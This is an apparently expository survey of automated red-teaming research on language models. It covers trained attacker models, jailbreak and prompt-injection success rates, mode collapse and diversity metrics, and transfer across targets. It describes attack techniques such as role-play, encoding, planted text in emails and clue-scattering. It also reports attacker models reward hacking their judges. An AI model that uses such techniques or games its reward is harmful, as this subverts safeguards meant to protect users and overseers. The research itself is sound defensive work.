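The method succeeded on 86.5% of the 520 AdvBench requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75.4% against Llama 2 7B. PAIR succeeded on 62.5% and 25.4%, respectively. A method that draws forbidden words as pictures made of characters did about as well as the first method on GPT-3.5 Turbo (87.1%) but much worse on Llama 2 (43.5%).

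These rates come from keyword matching. A reply counts as a success if it contains none of 49 phrases associated with refusal and the rewrite scored at least 3 for similarity. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this method can produce errors in both directions. A vague, useless reply may count as a success, while a harmful one that mentions the activity is illegal counts as a failure.

The average harm scores, 4.2 and 3.8 out of 5, suggest that many of the successes were real. But the judge is instructed to score harm using the reply and the rewritten request, so only the similarity score connects the result to the original goal. One published rewrite broadens a request about a weapon so much that a model could answer it without helping anyone build one.

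Huang and colleagues also tried the trained attackers, without further training, on nine models that included the two original targets. The attacker trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on 79.8% of requests on average and the one trained on Llama 2 on 76.1%, with about 20 queries per request. The attackers still wrote new prompts for each model and built on the best ones, so the result shows that their way of rewording requests transfers, but not that finished prompts transfer this well.

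All nine targets are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, the main GPT-3.5 Turbo version from January 2024, and the newest from July 2024. The success rates are out of date, but the weakness persists in at least one newer model, Gemma 4, which answered far more of Karne's indirect requests than of the blunt versions.

The rewrites were also somewhat useful for defence. Huang and colleagues used three other sets of harmful requests to test a Llama 2 model with little safety training.

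| Safety training | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 60.2% |
| Original AdvBench requests with safe replies | 18.4% |
| Rewritten AdvBench requests with safe replies | 12.1% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training, and the rewrites added about six points. The test requests were not rewritten, so the experiment shows that the rewrites made better general training material, but not how well the model would resist a new round of rewording.

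#### Many attempts or many revisions?

Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, question whether the attacker needs to revise its prompts. Their attacker gets a description of the forbidden behaviour, with no human-written strategies, and writes at least a thousand prompts in one go. They test these on smaller open models in place of the real target, and keep as candidates only the prompts that draw a harmful reply every time. They found that this can work better than repeated refinement for the same amount of computing.

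That fits Bayoumi and colleagues' finding that an attacker did almost as well when it couldn't read the target's replies. Chao and colleagues also found that many short sessions generally worked better than a few long ones. The target's replies help attackers choose among prompts, but there is weaker evidence that attackers learn much from reading them.

In a second version of their method, Hu and colleagues use the candidates as training data. They pair high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and train the attacker to prefer the high-scoring ones. They can also pair successful prompts that sound natural with successful prompts that sound awkward, which teaches the attacker fluency separately from success.

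### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the attacker generates attempts throughout its training, and each attempt's reward makes similar attempts more or less likely. One common method compares each reward with the mean for attempts at the same task. Suppose an attacker makes four attempts and only the first succeeds, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, and the attacker learns nothing from them.

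Almost every attempt against a well-defended target fails, so in AUTO-RT, Liu and colleagues also rewarded partial success. They trained a copy of the target on toxic text to weaken its safeguards, then gave the attacker a small reward for prompts that worked only on the copy and a larger one for prompts that also worked on the real target.

In AUTO-RT, one model proposes a general attack strategy and another applies it to a particular request. Before sending the resulting prompt to the target, the system checks that the strategy isn't too similar to earlier ones and that the prompt preserves the original request. If either check fails, the system ends the attempt and applies a penalty.

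Liu and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of obtaining strategies. The table shows the average success rate of each method's 100 best strategies on harmful requests kept out of training. Both target models date from 2023.

| Source of the strategies | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (open request) | 24.8% | 0.5% |
| A model shown four examples | 29.6% | 6.8% |
| Training on successful strategies | 36.9% | 6.7% |
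| Plain reinforcement learning | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| AUTO-RT | 56.4% | 13.5% |

On Llama 2, plain reinforcement learning did no better than asking openly, as one would expect if the attacker had almost no successes to learn from. Training the attacker on successful strategies worked better but produced the most repetitive strategies, a common problem with trained attackers.

#### An attacker for goals it has never seen

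The systems described so far mostly pursue harms that ordinary content-safety judges recognise. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including new goals for which nobody has built a judge. Their examples include getting a model to leak data through a web address.

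For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, possible ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for deciding whether a reply achieves the goal. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, uses these materials to write an attack, and a judge applies the rubric to the target's reply. A successful attack earns the most reward, a failed one earns little, and output too garbled to contain an attack earns the least. Since the large model can write a rubric for any goal, training doesn't require a specialised detector.

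The researchers took the attacker's goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, and kept some of the goals for testing only. They compared the trained attacker with the same model before training, giving both the same materials.

| Goals | Untrained | Trained | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85% | Model with rubric |
| Absent from training | 20.9% | 29.4% | garak's detectors |

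The attacker learned something general, but much less than its performance on familiar goals suggests. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, but 29.4% is the fairer figure to report because the researchers' validation test had picked that version as best. The results for familiar and unseen goals also use different judges, so the gap between 85% and 29.4% isn't purely a loss of skill. Both attackers scored zero on some unseen goals because the large model, while writing the materials, had changed the goal so much that it no longer matched what the detector checked for.

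Longer training kept improving the attacker's results on familiar goals, but its success on some unseen goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues think the attacker was starting to overfit. The tests also used only fairly small open models as targets.

The choice of judge affected what the attacker learned. In early experiments, the researchers trained an attacker on a single goal with a garak detector as its judge. This attacker engaged in reward hacking more often, earning the reward without doing what the designers intended. For instance, if a judge counted any street address as a leaked venue, an attacker could succeed by asking the party assistant for the nearest pharmacy's address. The researchers saw no significant reward hacking when they used varied goals and rubrics.

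Again, an attack can score well without implicit wording. The trained attacker often used role-play and the disguises suggested in its instructions. It had learned to carry out a disguise well, but another model had usually chosen which one to use.

### Choosing known strategies or inventing new ones

Some systems build on known methods. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned 47 published jailbreaks into programs that a coding agent can run. The agent can revise one method, merge two, or propose another after studying the collection and the record of past attempts. A new method stays in the collection only if it beats the methods it is compared with.

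Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate on four development targets from 18.8% to 47.3%. One of the improved methods was Puzzler, which scatters clues for the target to piece together. On 50 goals that the agent hadn't practised on, revision raised Puzzler's success rate from 26.9% to 70.0% across seven recent models, four of which were development targets. A fixed implicit attack can therefore stop working well while the idea behind it remains useful.

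Another of their tests measured how much the collection helps an agent. With ten queries per goal against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent Kimi-Code achieved 5 of 20 goals on its own, 10 with the published methods, and 15 with both the published and the evolved methods. The sample is small, but the result doesn't suggest that the agent could quickly reinvent everything in the collection.

Other developers say that their attackers invent strategies. Liu and colleagues say AUTO-RT finds strategies from scratch, and Wallace and colleagues describe the attacks of OpenAI's GPT-Red as novel. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* presents an attacker that discovers new strategies, although its developers gave it initial insights that GPT-4o extracted from jailbreak papers.

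Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* that earlier systems only select, combine or refine known strategies, while their own, EvoSynth, creates new methods. One agent proposes an idea for an attack, another writes a program that turns a harmful request into a prompt, and a third runs the program and carries on the conversation with the target. If an attack fails, the system can rewrite the program as well as the prompt.

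Their main evidence for invention is the variety of the prompts. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between the embeddings. The median distance was about 0.82, compared with 0.63 for X-Teaming, a system that plans attacks with known strategies. But this measures how much the texts differ, and very different texts can use the same method, as when a guest asks for the venue inside a pirate story and then inside a courtroom drama.

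Chen and colleagues also found that removing the agent that writes programs cut the average success rate from 95.9% to 68.1%. The programs can help without containing new ideas, though. Their prime example assembles a story from randomly chosen parts and disguises it with layers of encoding. Fiction and encoding are both old tricks, even if nobody had combined them in this way.

In a more informative test of AUTO-RT, Liu and colleagues defended the target against the first batch of strategies, then let each attacker try again. On Vicuna 7B, AUTO-RT's success rate fell only from 56.4% to 46.8%, while the attacker trained on successful strategies fell from 36.9% to 5.2%. AUTO-RT's later strategies therefore did not just repeat its earlier ones, though they may still have been familiar to anyone who follows jailbreak research.

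The same doubt applies to *ATTCK-R* (2026), an attacker that keeps a list of tactics and adds to it. Its developers had not supplied two of the eight tactics that appeared most often in its final lists. Judging by their names, both build up context step by step, which people already did in multi-message attacks. A tactic the developers didn't supply may also come from the attacker model's training data, which probably includes a good deal of writing about jailbreaks.

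Showing that a strategy is new to the world requires comparing it with what people already know. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) has a language model compare each candidate with a list of known manipulations and call it novel only if it fits none of them. The result depends heavily on how broad the entries are. If the list includes an entry as broad as "role-play", very few candidates will count as novel, but if all the entries are narrow, trivial variants will count too.

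According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills, and a compact dictionary of these skills can reconstruct unseen attacks with high fidelity. An attack that such a dictionary couldn't reconstruct would be a good candidate for a real invention. Ma and colleagues reached a compatible result when they broke their 65 retained methods down into 364 mechanisms. The strongest attacks often came from new combinations of mechanisms and didn't consistently include the most frequently reused ones.

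Extending AUTO-RT's test would give better evidence of invention. Researchers could fix a list of known mechanisms before the search, train a target to resist them individually and in combination, and see whether the attacker still succeeds. If the attack succeeded, but failed once the supposedly new mechanism was removed, the attacker would have found something that the known mechanisms don't cover.

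## Why do automated attackers settle on one kind of attack?

Most training methods reward an attacker model for success, and an attacker can succeed without varying its attacks, as attackers with repetitive strategies did in Liu and colleagues' tests. When an attacker narrows to one or a few kinds of attack, researchers call it mode collapse.

Collapse onto one kind of attack is a problem for a red team, which wants to find and fix as many of the target's weaknesses as it can. It matters less to an attacker who only wants a single piece of information, because one question that works is enough.

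### How a small advantage takes over

Suppose three kinds of question can get the venue out of the party assistant. Asking for an address to give the taxi driver works 90% of the time, asking about parking works 80% of the time, and asking for a poem about the evening works 10% of the time. If an attacker uses them in shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, its expected success rate is

0.9*p*₁ + 0.8*p*₂ + 0.1*p*₃.

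Each attempt the attacker moves from parking to taxis raises the expected number of successes by 0.1, so the overall success rate is highest when *p*₁ = 1. The attacker could instead use each kind in proportion to its success rate, by dividing each rate by their total, 1.8.

| Kind of question | Success rate | Share if the attacker maximises success | Share in proportion to success |
|---|---|---|---|
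| Taxi | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Parking | 80% | 0% | 44% |
| Poem | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Overall success rate | | 90% | 81% |

Proportional sampling costs nine points of success, but it keeps the parking question in regular use and the poem in occasional use.

An attacker can start with varied attacks and gradually lose that variety. Suppose it begins by using three attacks equally often and, after each round, imitates only its successful attempts. After one round the shares are 50%, 44% and 6%, proportional to the attacks' success rates. With further training, the taxi question's share reaches 76% after ten rounds, 91% after twenty and 99% after forty. By then the attacker has almost stopped asking the parking question, even though it still works 80% of the time.

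### What happens in real training runs

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that their training method tended to narrow attacks to a few framings, although their best attacker succeeded on about 90% of goals against GPT-4.1. They tried two techniques that keep an attacker's word choices more random, but random word choice mostly produces new wordings of the same idea. One technique increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

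In November 2026, Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, published two studies of the problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reproduced the collapse in three training runs. In each round, the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals and received a reward only when an attack succeeded. After every second round, Tava also trained the target, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, to refuse attacks that had worked.

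Tava measured how varied the attacks were on 26 other goals by taking the mean distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal. After 24 rounds, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. Over the same rounds, the share of goals on which the attacker succeeded at its first attempt rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 14% of the successes in the first three rounds and 63% in the last three.

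The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause by comparing three versions of the training. The target kept learning in the first version, as before, and stayed fixed in the second. In the third, the target kept learning but the attacker's learning rate was halved.

| Measure | Target learns | Target fixed | Target learns, attacker's learning rate halved |
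|---|---|---|---|
| Variety after 12 rounds (start = 1) | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Variety after 24 rounds | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Mean distance after 24 rounds (start = 0.211) | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.151 |
| Share of valid attacks with the most common opening, last four rounds | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

An attack's opening is its first four words. In the first version, the most common opening appeared in only 7% to 16% of attacks in rounds 7 to 11.

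The attacks also became less varied when the target was fixed, so collapse doesn't require the target to learn. The target's learning seems to have delayed collapse by about six rounds. Halving the learning rate delayed it further, partly because the attacker also took longer to succeed.

Tava suggests that some attacks have a small advantage and that rewarding only success amplifies it. In the last six rounds against a learning target, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. As in the party example, the attacker had mostly abandoned attacks that still worked well. From the first round, the successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, so an attacker that learned from them would tend to produce a narrower range of attacks.

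This explanation fits the records, but Tava didn't test it by changing the reward. The advantage might also come from the judge, if it tends to score one style of attack as successful. Each version also had only one run, so the exact length of the delay is uncertain. The first two versions had identical settings until the target's first update, after round two, but their variety already differed by then (0.92 and 1.07).

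### Rewarding attempts that differ

The most direct remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, using an attacker about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo.

They first used a language model to produce thousands of specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal in a row and could see its earlier ones. For every attempt after the first, the main part of the reward was

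*S*(*x*) × (1 − maxₜ sim(*x*, *x*ₜ)),

where *S*(*x*) is the success score of the new attempt *x*, and sim(*x*, *x*ₜ) is its similarity to an earlier attempt *x*ₜ. Only the most similar earlier attempt counts.

Suppose a guest has already asked the taxi question. A rewording with a 90% chance of success and a similarity of 0.9 to the original would have an expected reward of 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. The parking question, with an 80% chance of success and a similarity of 0.3, would have an expected reward of 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. Because the reward multiplies success by dissimilarity, a highly original question that fails gets no reward.

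An attacker could also earn this reward by changing the subject while keeping the same trick. To prevent this, one version removes the part of each embedding that varies with the goal before measuring similarity, so the rest should mostly reflect style.

The table shows results on 654 goals not used in training. Variety is the mean distance between attacks. The curiosity reward is an earlier method that penalises similarity to attacks from previous batches.

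| Training | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Specific goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Specific goals and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method produced much more varied attacks, but its success rate was 17 points lower. These success rates measure only how often OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. The two versions that rewarded variety passed the tests written for the specific goals only 3% of the time. The training reward averaged the classifier's score with the score from the goal's own test, and the attacker had mostly learned to elicit replies that the classifier would flag.

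The method did better on indirect prompt injections, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and its style variety was 0.62, compared with 0.78.

The reward compares each attempt only with earlier attempts in the same series. An attacker could therefore learn one routine of five different attacks and repeat it for every goal, which would still be better than repeating a single attack.

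### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, changes the aim of training instead of adding a bonus. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the last column of the party table. Let *π*(*x*) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x*, *R*(*x*) the prompt's reward, and *Z* the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. A common version of the training minimises

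(log *Z* + log *π*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))².

The loss is zero for every prompt only if *π*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. With the three party questions, *Z* is 1.8, so the attacker should ask the taxi question with probability 0.9/1.8 = 50%. If it asks that question more often, the loss rises, even though the question works better than any other.

Proportional sampling can still produce a narrow set of attacks, because it applies to individual prompts rather than to kinds of attack. If there were 1,000 ways to word the taxi question and 10 ways to word the parking question, all equally successful, only about 1% of the attacks would be about parking.

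Designers also often sharpen the reward. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, set it to

*R*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*β*),

where *p*₀(*x*) is the probability of the prompt under a reference language model, which keeps the text natural, and *r*(*x*) is the expected harmfulness score of the reply. They set *β* to 0.1. If the three party questions were equally natural and had scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their shares would be 73%, 27% and 0.02%. The attacker would keep the second kind but would practically never use the third.

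#### Doing without the total

Nobody can compute *Z* for real prompts, because it covers every possible text. The system has to estimate it during training, and Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stable-GFlowNet* that errors in the estimate make training unstable and can cause collapse. For example, if the estimate is too low, every prompt in a batch seems too rare, so training makes them all more likely, whether or not they should be.

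Their remedy is to compare prompts in pairs:

(log [*π*(*x*₁)/*π*(*x*₂)] − log [*R*(*x*₁)/*R*(*x*₂)])².

*Z* cancels out, so the attacker only has to learn that the taxi and parking questions should occur in a ratio of 9 to 8, which it can do without knowing how many other questions exist. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker is the same as before.

They also made two changes to deal with unreliable rewards. Training ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise. The judge had also been giving some gibberish moderate harmfulness scores, which drew attackers towards it, so a prompt now gets almost no reward if its seven least predictable tokens are too improbable on average.

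Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 attacks with each method against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and grouped similar successful attacks. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 92% of the time but found only 3 distinct attacks. A plain GFlowNet succeeded 94% of the time and found about 18. The stabilised GFlowNet succeeded 93% of the time and found 134.

The gibberish filter contributed more to this improvement than the pairwise comparison did. In a separate test, the plain objective found 14 distinct attacks when the researchers used a reference model to keep the text natural. Replacing the reference model with the filter raised the count to 67, comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. Comparing each prompt with the average of its batch also removes the need for *Z*, and it found 106 attacks, about as many as comparing pairs.

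### Retraining the target to close off old attacks

Active Attacks, the method that Yun and colleagues introduced, leaves the attacker's objective alone and changes the target. It works in rounds:

1. The attacker trains against the current target, and the system saves every prompt that draws a harmful reply.
2. The system trains the target to refuse the saved prompts.
3. The attacker goes back to its starting state and loses its record of past attempts.
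4. The next round begins against the retrained target.

If the party assistant learned to refuse taxi questions, the parking question would become the best option. Once the assistant refused that too, the poem would be worth trying, even for an attacker rewarded only for success. The reset matters because an attacker that had specialised in taxi questions might rarely try anything else.

In the main experiments, the attacker was a GFlowNet that trained for 5,000 steps, with a reset every 1,000. Retraining the target added about 6% to the training time.

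Yun and colleagues published sample prompts from each method against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sorted into the 11 hazard categories of the safety filter Llama Guard 2. Active Attacks found prompts in 6 categories, while the samples from each earlier method all fell into one. The samples from reinforcement learning, both with and without a novelty reward, were about non-violent crime, mainly computer break-ins. Those from the plain GFlowNet were all about finding out where somebody lives.

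The harm in these tests was often slight. For example, the sample prompt for specialised advice, one of the six categories, was an ordinary question about the treatment for a disease. The target's replies were also limited to 30 tokens, so the judge received only the beginning of an answer.

Tava's attacker collapsed even though the target kept learning, which only appears to conflict with these results. Tava didn't reset the attacker, and each update to the target was small, at about 12 training steps. The attacker was still succeeding 57% to 65% of the time in the last four rounds, so the target had evidently not learned to resist the attack that the attacker used most. Retraining the target pushes an attacker towards a new attack only if the old one stops working.

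### How to measure variety

The two studies also used different measures, and an attacker could do well on one and badly on the other. Yun and colleagues let their attacker choose its own subjects and counted how many it covered. Tava assigned the goals and measured how much the attacks for each goal differed from one another.

Tava's measure, embedding distance, is the most common. It requires no list of categories, but it depends on features that have little to do with strategy, such as length. In Tava's first study, the longest attacks were closer together than the shortest ones even before training, and attacks grew longer during training. By the end, 61–63% of the starting variety remained. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised this to 68–72%, so length explains part of the decline, but not most of it.

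Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could easily raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they penalised long prompts. They also noticed that attacks trained with the curiosity reward looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though their variety scores seemed high.

Counting shared words is a poor substitute for measuring embedding distance. In the tracing study, a measure based on three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value while the embedding distance fell by up to half. Attacks on the same goal shared few such sequences at the start, so the measure was already near its maximum.

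Category coverage avoids some of these problems. Yun and colleagues proposed it after finding that prompts with a high embedding distance could still all belong to one category. Their score is the average distance between category labels, which equals the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories. For kinds of attack with shares of 50%, 44% and 6%, the score would be

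1 − (0.50² + 0.44² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.55,

and for an attacker with only one kind it would be zero.

The score is based on hazard categories, which describe an attack's subject, not its method. An attacker would score high for using the same trick on 11 subjects but get zero if it found 11 tricks for a single goal. Because the score also treats harmless prompts as a twelfth category, an attacker would score 0.5 if half its prompts were harmless and the rest fell in one hazard category.

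A third option is to group similar successful attacks and count the groups. The table shows how much the choice of measure matters for four attackers that Kwon and colleagues compared. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attacker that other researchers trained on a range of targets. The first grouping method puts attacks together if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and the second finds dense clusters. The group counts come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the averages given earlier.

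| Attacker | Mean distance | Groups by threshold | Dense clusters | Hazard categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown examples | 0.72 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.80 | 78 | 8 | 7 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.33 | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.48 | 107 | 81 | 7 |

Stable-GFlowNet ranks third by mean distance but first by either count of groups. Those counts depend on the number of successful attacks as well as their variety. Jailbreak-R1 had only 79 successful attacks, but they formed 78 groups, while Stable-GFlowNet had 976 in 107 groups. A red team that wants many working attacks would prefer Stable-GFlowNet, but Jailbreak-R1 has more variety per success.

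None of these measures directly identifies the trick that makes an attack work. Tava tried to identify it by matching each attack to the most similar of seven short strategy descriptions. In one of the three runs, the successful attacks ended up spread over four strategies, yet the embedding distance fell about as much as in the other two. Either the attacks within each strategy had become more alike, or the labels were too coarse to show the change. Tava had no human labels to check which explanation was right.

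### What a narrow attacker teaches the target

An attacker can have a high success rate even after it has collapsed into using one kind of attack. By the end of each of Tava's runs, the attacker succeeded at least once in eight attempts on every test goal. A developer who looked only at that figure would think the red team was excellent, and might train the target on thousands of attacks that all teach it to resist the same pattern.

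Yun and colleagues tested how well such training works. They trained copies of four small models to refuse the attacks that each method had found, then attacked every copy with every method. The table gives the average attack success rates.

| Target trained on attacks from | Plain reinforcement learning | Novelty reward | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
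| Plain reinforcement learning | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty reward | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Every trained target resisted the attacks it had trained on, so a developer who tested only against those would think the problem was solved. The target trained on attacks from plain reinforcement learning still failed against more than half of the prompts from Active Attacks.

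On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the target trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the target trained on Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues present this as a more than 400-fold advantage. The ratio is that large mainly because the 0.07% rate is close to zero, and the 31% rate had a standard deviation of about 26 points across three runs. The comparison also somewhat favours Active Attacks, because its first round is an ordinary GFlowNet run, so the target trained on Active Attacks has already seen that kind of attack.

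Excessive refusal could also explain the near-perfect last row. The researchers trained the targets on harmful prompts paired with refusals, which can teach a model to refuse harmless requests too. The Qwen target trained on Active Attacks did about as well as the original on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure how many harmless requests it would refuse.

Bullwinkel and colleagues checked for over-refusal on a target that trained alongside their attacker. It answered 94% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in one test set, down from 96% before training. The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 19% to 5%, but that of a well-known family of human-written role-play jailbreaks fell only from 39% to 24%. They think the narrow range of attacks in training may explain this weakness. There was still some generalisation, though, because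 the success rate on WildJailbreak, another collection of jailbreaks, fell from 86% to 21%.

They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies, not just new wordings, or training it against a varied pool of targets. A developer could also add jailbreaks from other sources to the target's training, which would help even if the attacker's strategies never became more varied.

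## How does one attacker adapt to several target models?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training an attacker against a varied pool of targets, which works best if the attacker can tell the targets apart. Suppose two hosts use different models, X and Y, for their party assistants, and a guest knows three styles of question that might reveal the venue.

| Style | Success on X | Success on Y | Average |
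|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If a guest doesn't know which model is answering and thinks both are equally likely, their best choice is style C, which succeeds 40% of the time. Finding out first lets them use style A on model X and style B on model Y, which raises their success rate to 60%.

Even one test question helps. Suppose the guest tries style A once, keeps using it if it works and switches to B if it fails. The guest then ends up with the right style 60% of the time on X and 90% on Y, for an average of 75%. The next question succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 47.5%.

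The benefit comes from using that knowledge repeatedly. If the guest needs only one success and can ask two questions, asking in style C twice works 64% of the time, and so does trying A and then B. Adapting is more useful to a red team because it has many goals to try on the same target.

With the same numbers, an attacker trained for average success will learn to use C if it can't identify its target. An attacker trained only against X will learn to use A, which rarely works on Y. An attacker that can probe its target benefits from keeping both A and B.

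### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI built its internal attacker model, GPT-Red, to probe targets in this way. Wallace and colleagues, who described it in July 2026, started with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with about as much reinforcement learning compute as OpenAI's recent production models receive. GPT-Red trains mainly on prompt injection, both direct and indirect, and less on jailbreaks.

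GPT-Red trains in environments, each with a task for the target, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may write. The researchers made most of them from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used for training, such as browsing, handling email and writing code. The attacker can typically change one search result or email, or a few minor files, but not the user's instruction files. For example, the target might be sorting replies to a party invitation while the attacker controls the text of one reply and tries to get the venue sent to a stranger.

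Each round of training has the same steps:

1. The system picks an environment and one of several target models.
2. It picks a goal and a place for the attack, and shows the attacker a little of the context, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the target and submits a final version.
4. Automated checks look for broken rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
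5. The system inserts a valid attack, and the target continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker tests its drafts with a query tool, which runs the target and reports what the target did. The report often includes the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which most outside attackers wouldn't see.

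Bayoumi and colleagues' small attacker gained little from reading replies. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, however, tested a prompted attacker without GPT-Red's training and found that, for a fixed number of queries, it succeeded on more test cases when it revised its attacks in sequence than when it made independent attempts. The gap grew with the number of queries.

The validity checks guard against reward hacking, such as the attacker changing a part of a scenario that no real outsider could reach. Two more checks apply to jailbreak attempts. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate or reformat it, since the user would learn nothing new. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

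The rewards also differ by type of attack. A prompt injection is scored only on whether it achieves its goal. For a jailbreak, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, and the attacker tries to raise this score while the target tries to lower it. In the injection environments, the target is also rewarded for finishing its task, so it has less reason to resist attacks by refusing to do anything.

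Because the targets keep learning, an attack that works early in training may fail later. In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate dipped when the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the target, so the attacker had become stronger in general, not just against its latest target.

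### Why one target was not enough

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was learning too. Attackers trained against a target that never learned were also more prone to collapse, and they did well mainly against that target.

A measurement in Tava, whose much smaller attacker also collapsed against a learning target, may help explain this. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that most resembled an earlier failure. This advantage persisted even right after the target was updated, so the attacker had little incentive to try different kinds of attack.

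An attacker with one target also never needs to find out which target it faces, and adding a second may not change that. If style C worked 58% of the time on both X and Y, probing to identify the target could raise the success rate by only two points. Wallace and colleagues found it especially useful to include targets that resist different kinds of attack, because then no single attack works well on all of them.

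Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks often failed there, which the researchers interpret as evidence that GPT-Red had learned to inspect each opponent and tailor its attacks.

When an attack works on one model and fails on another, it is reasonable to think it is specialised to the first, but the failure isn't enough to establish this. An attack is specialised only if it works more reliably on its original target than on the others. Suppose questions in style C work 40% of the time on both model X and model Y, and an attacker submits to Y only the questions that have just worked on X. If each attempt is independent, they will fail 60% of the time on Y, but they will also fail 60% of the time if the attacker repeats them on X.

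### GPT-Red against new targets and human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's replica of the competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for humans.

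They caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in every respect. People may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider, and this test supplied the scenarios.

The 13% figure for humans is probably an average over individual attacks, because the participants in the original competition together broke even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A fair comparison between GPT-Red and a crowd would need the share of scenarios that hundreds of people could break between them.

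GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows more clearly what the training added. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. In another test, both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

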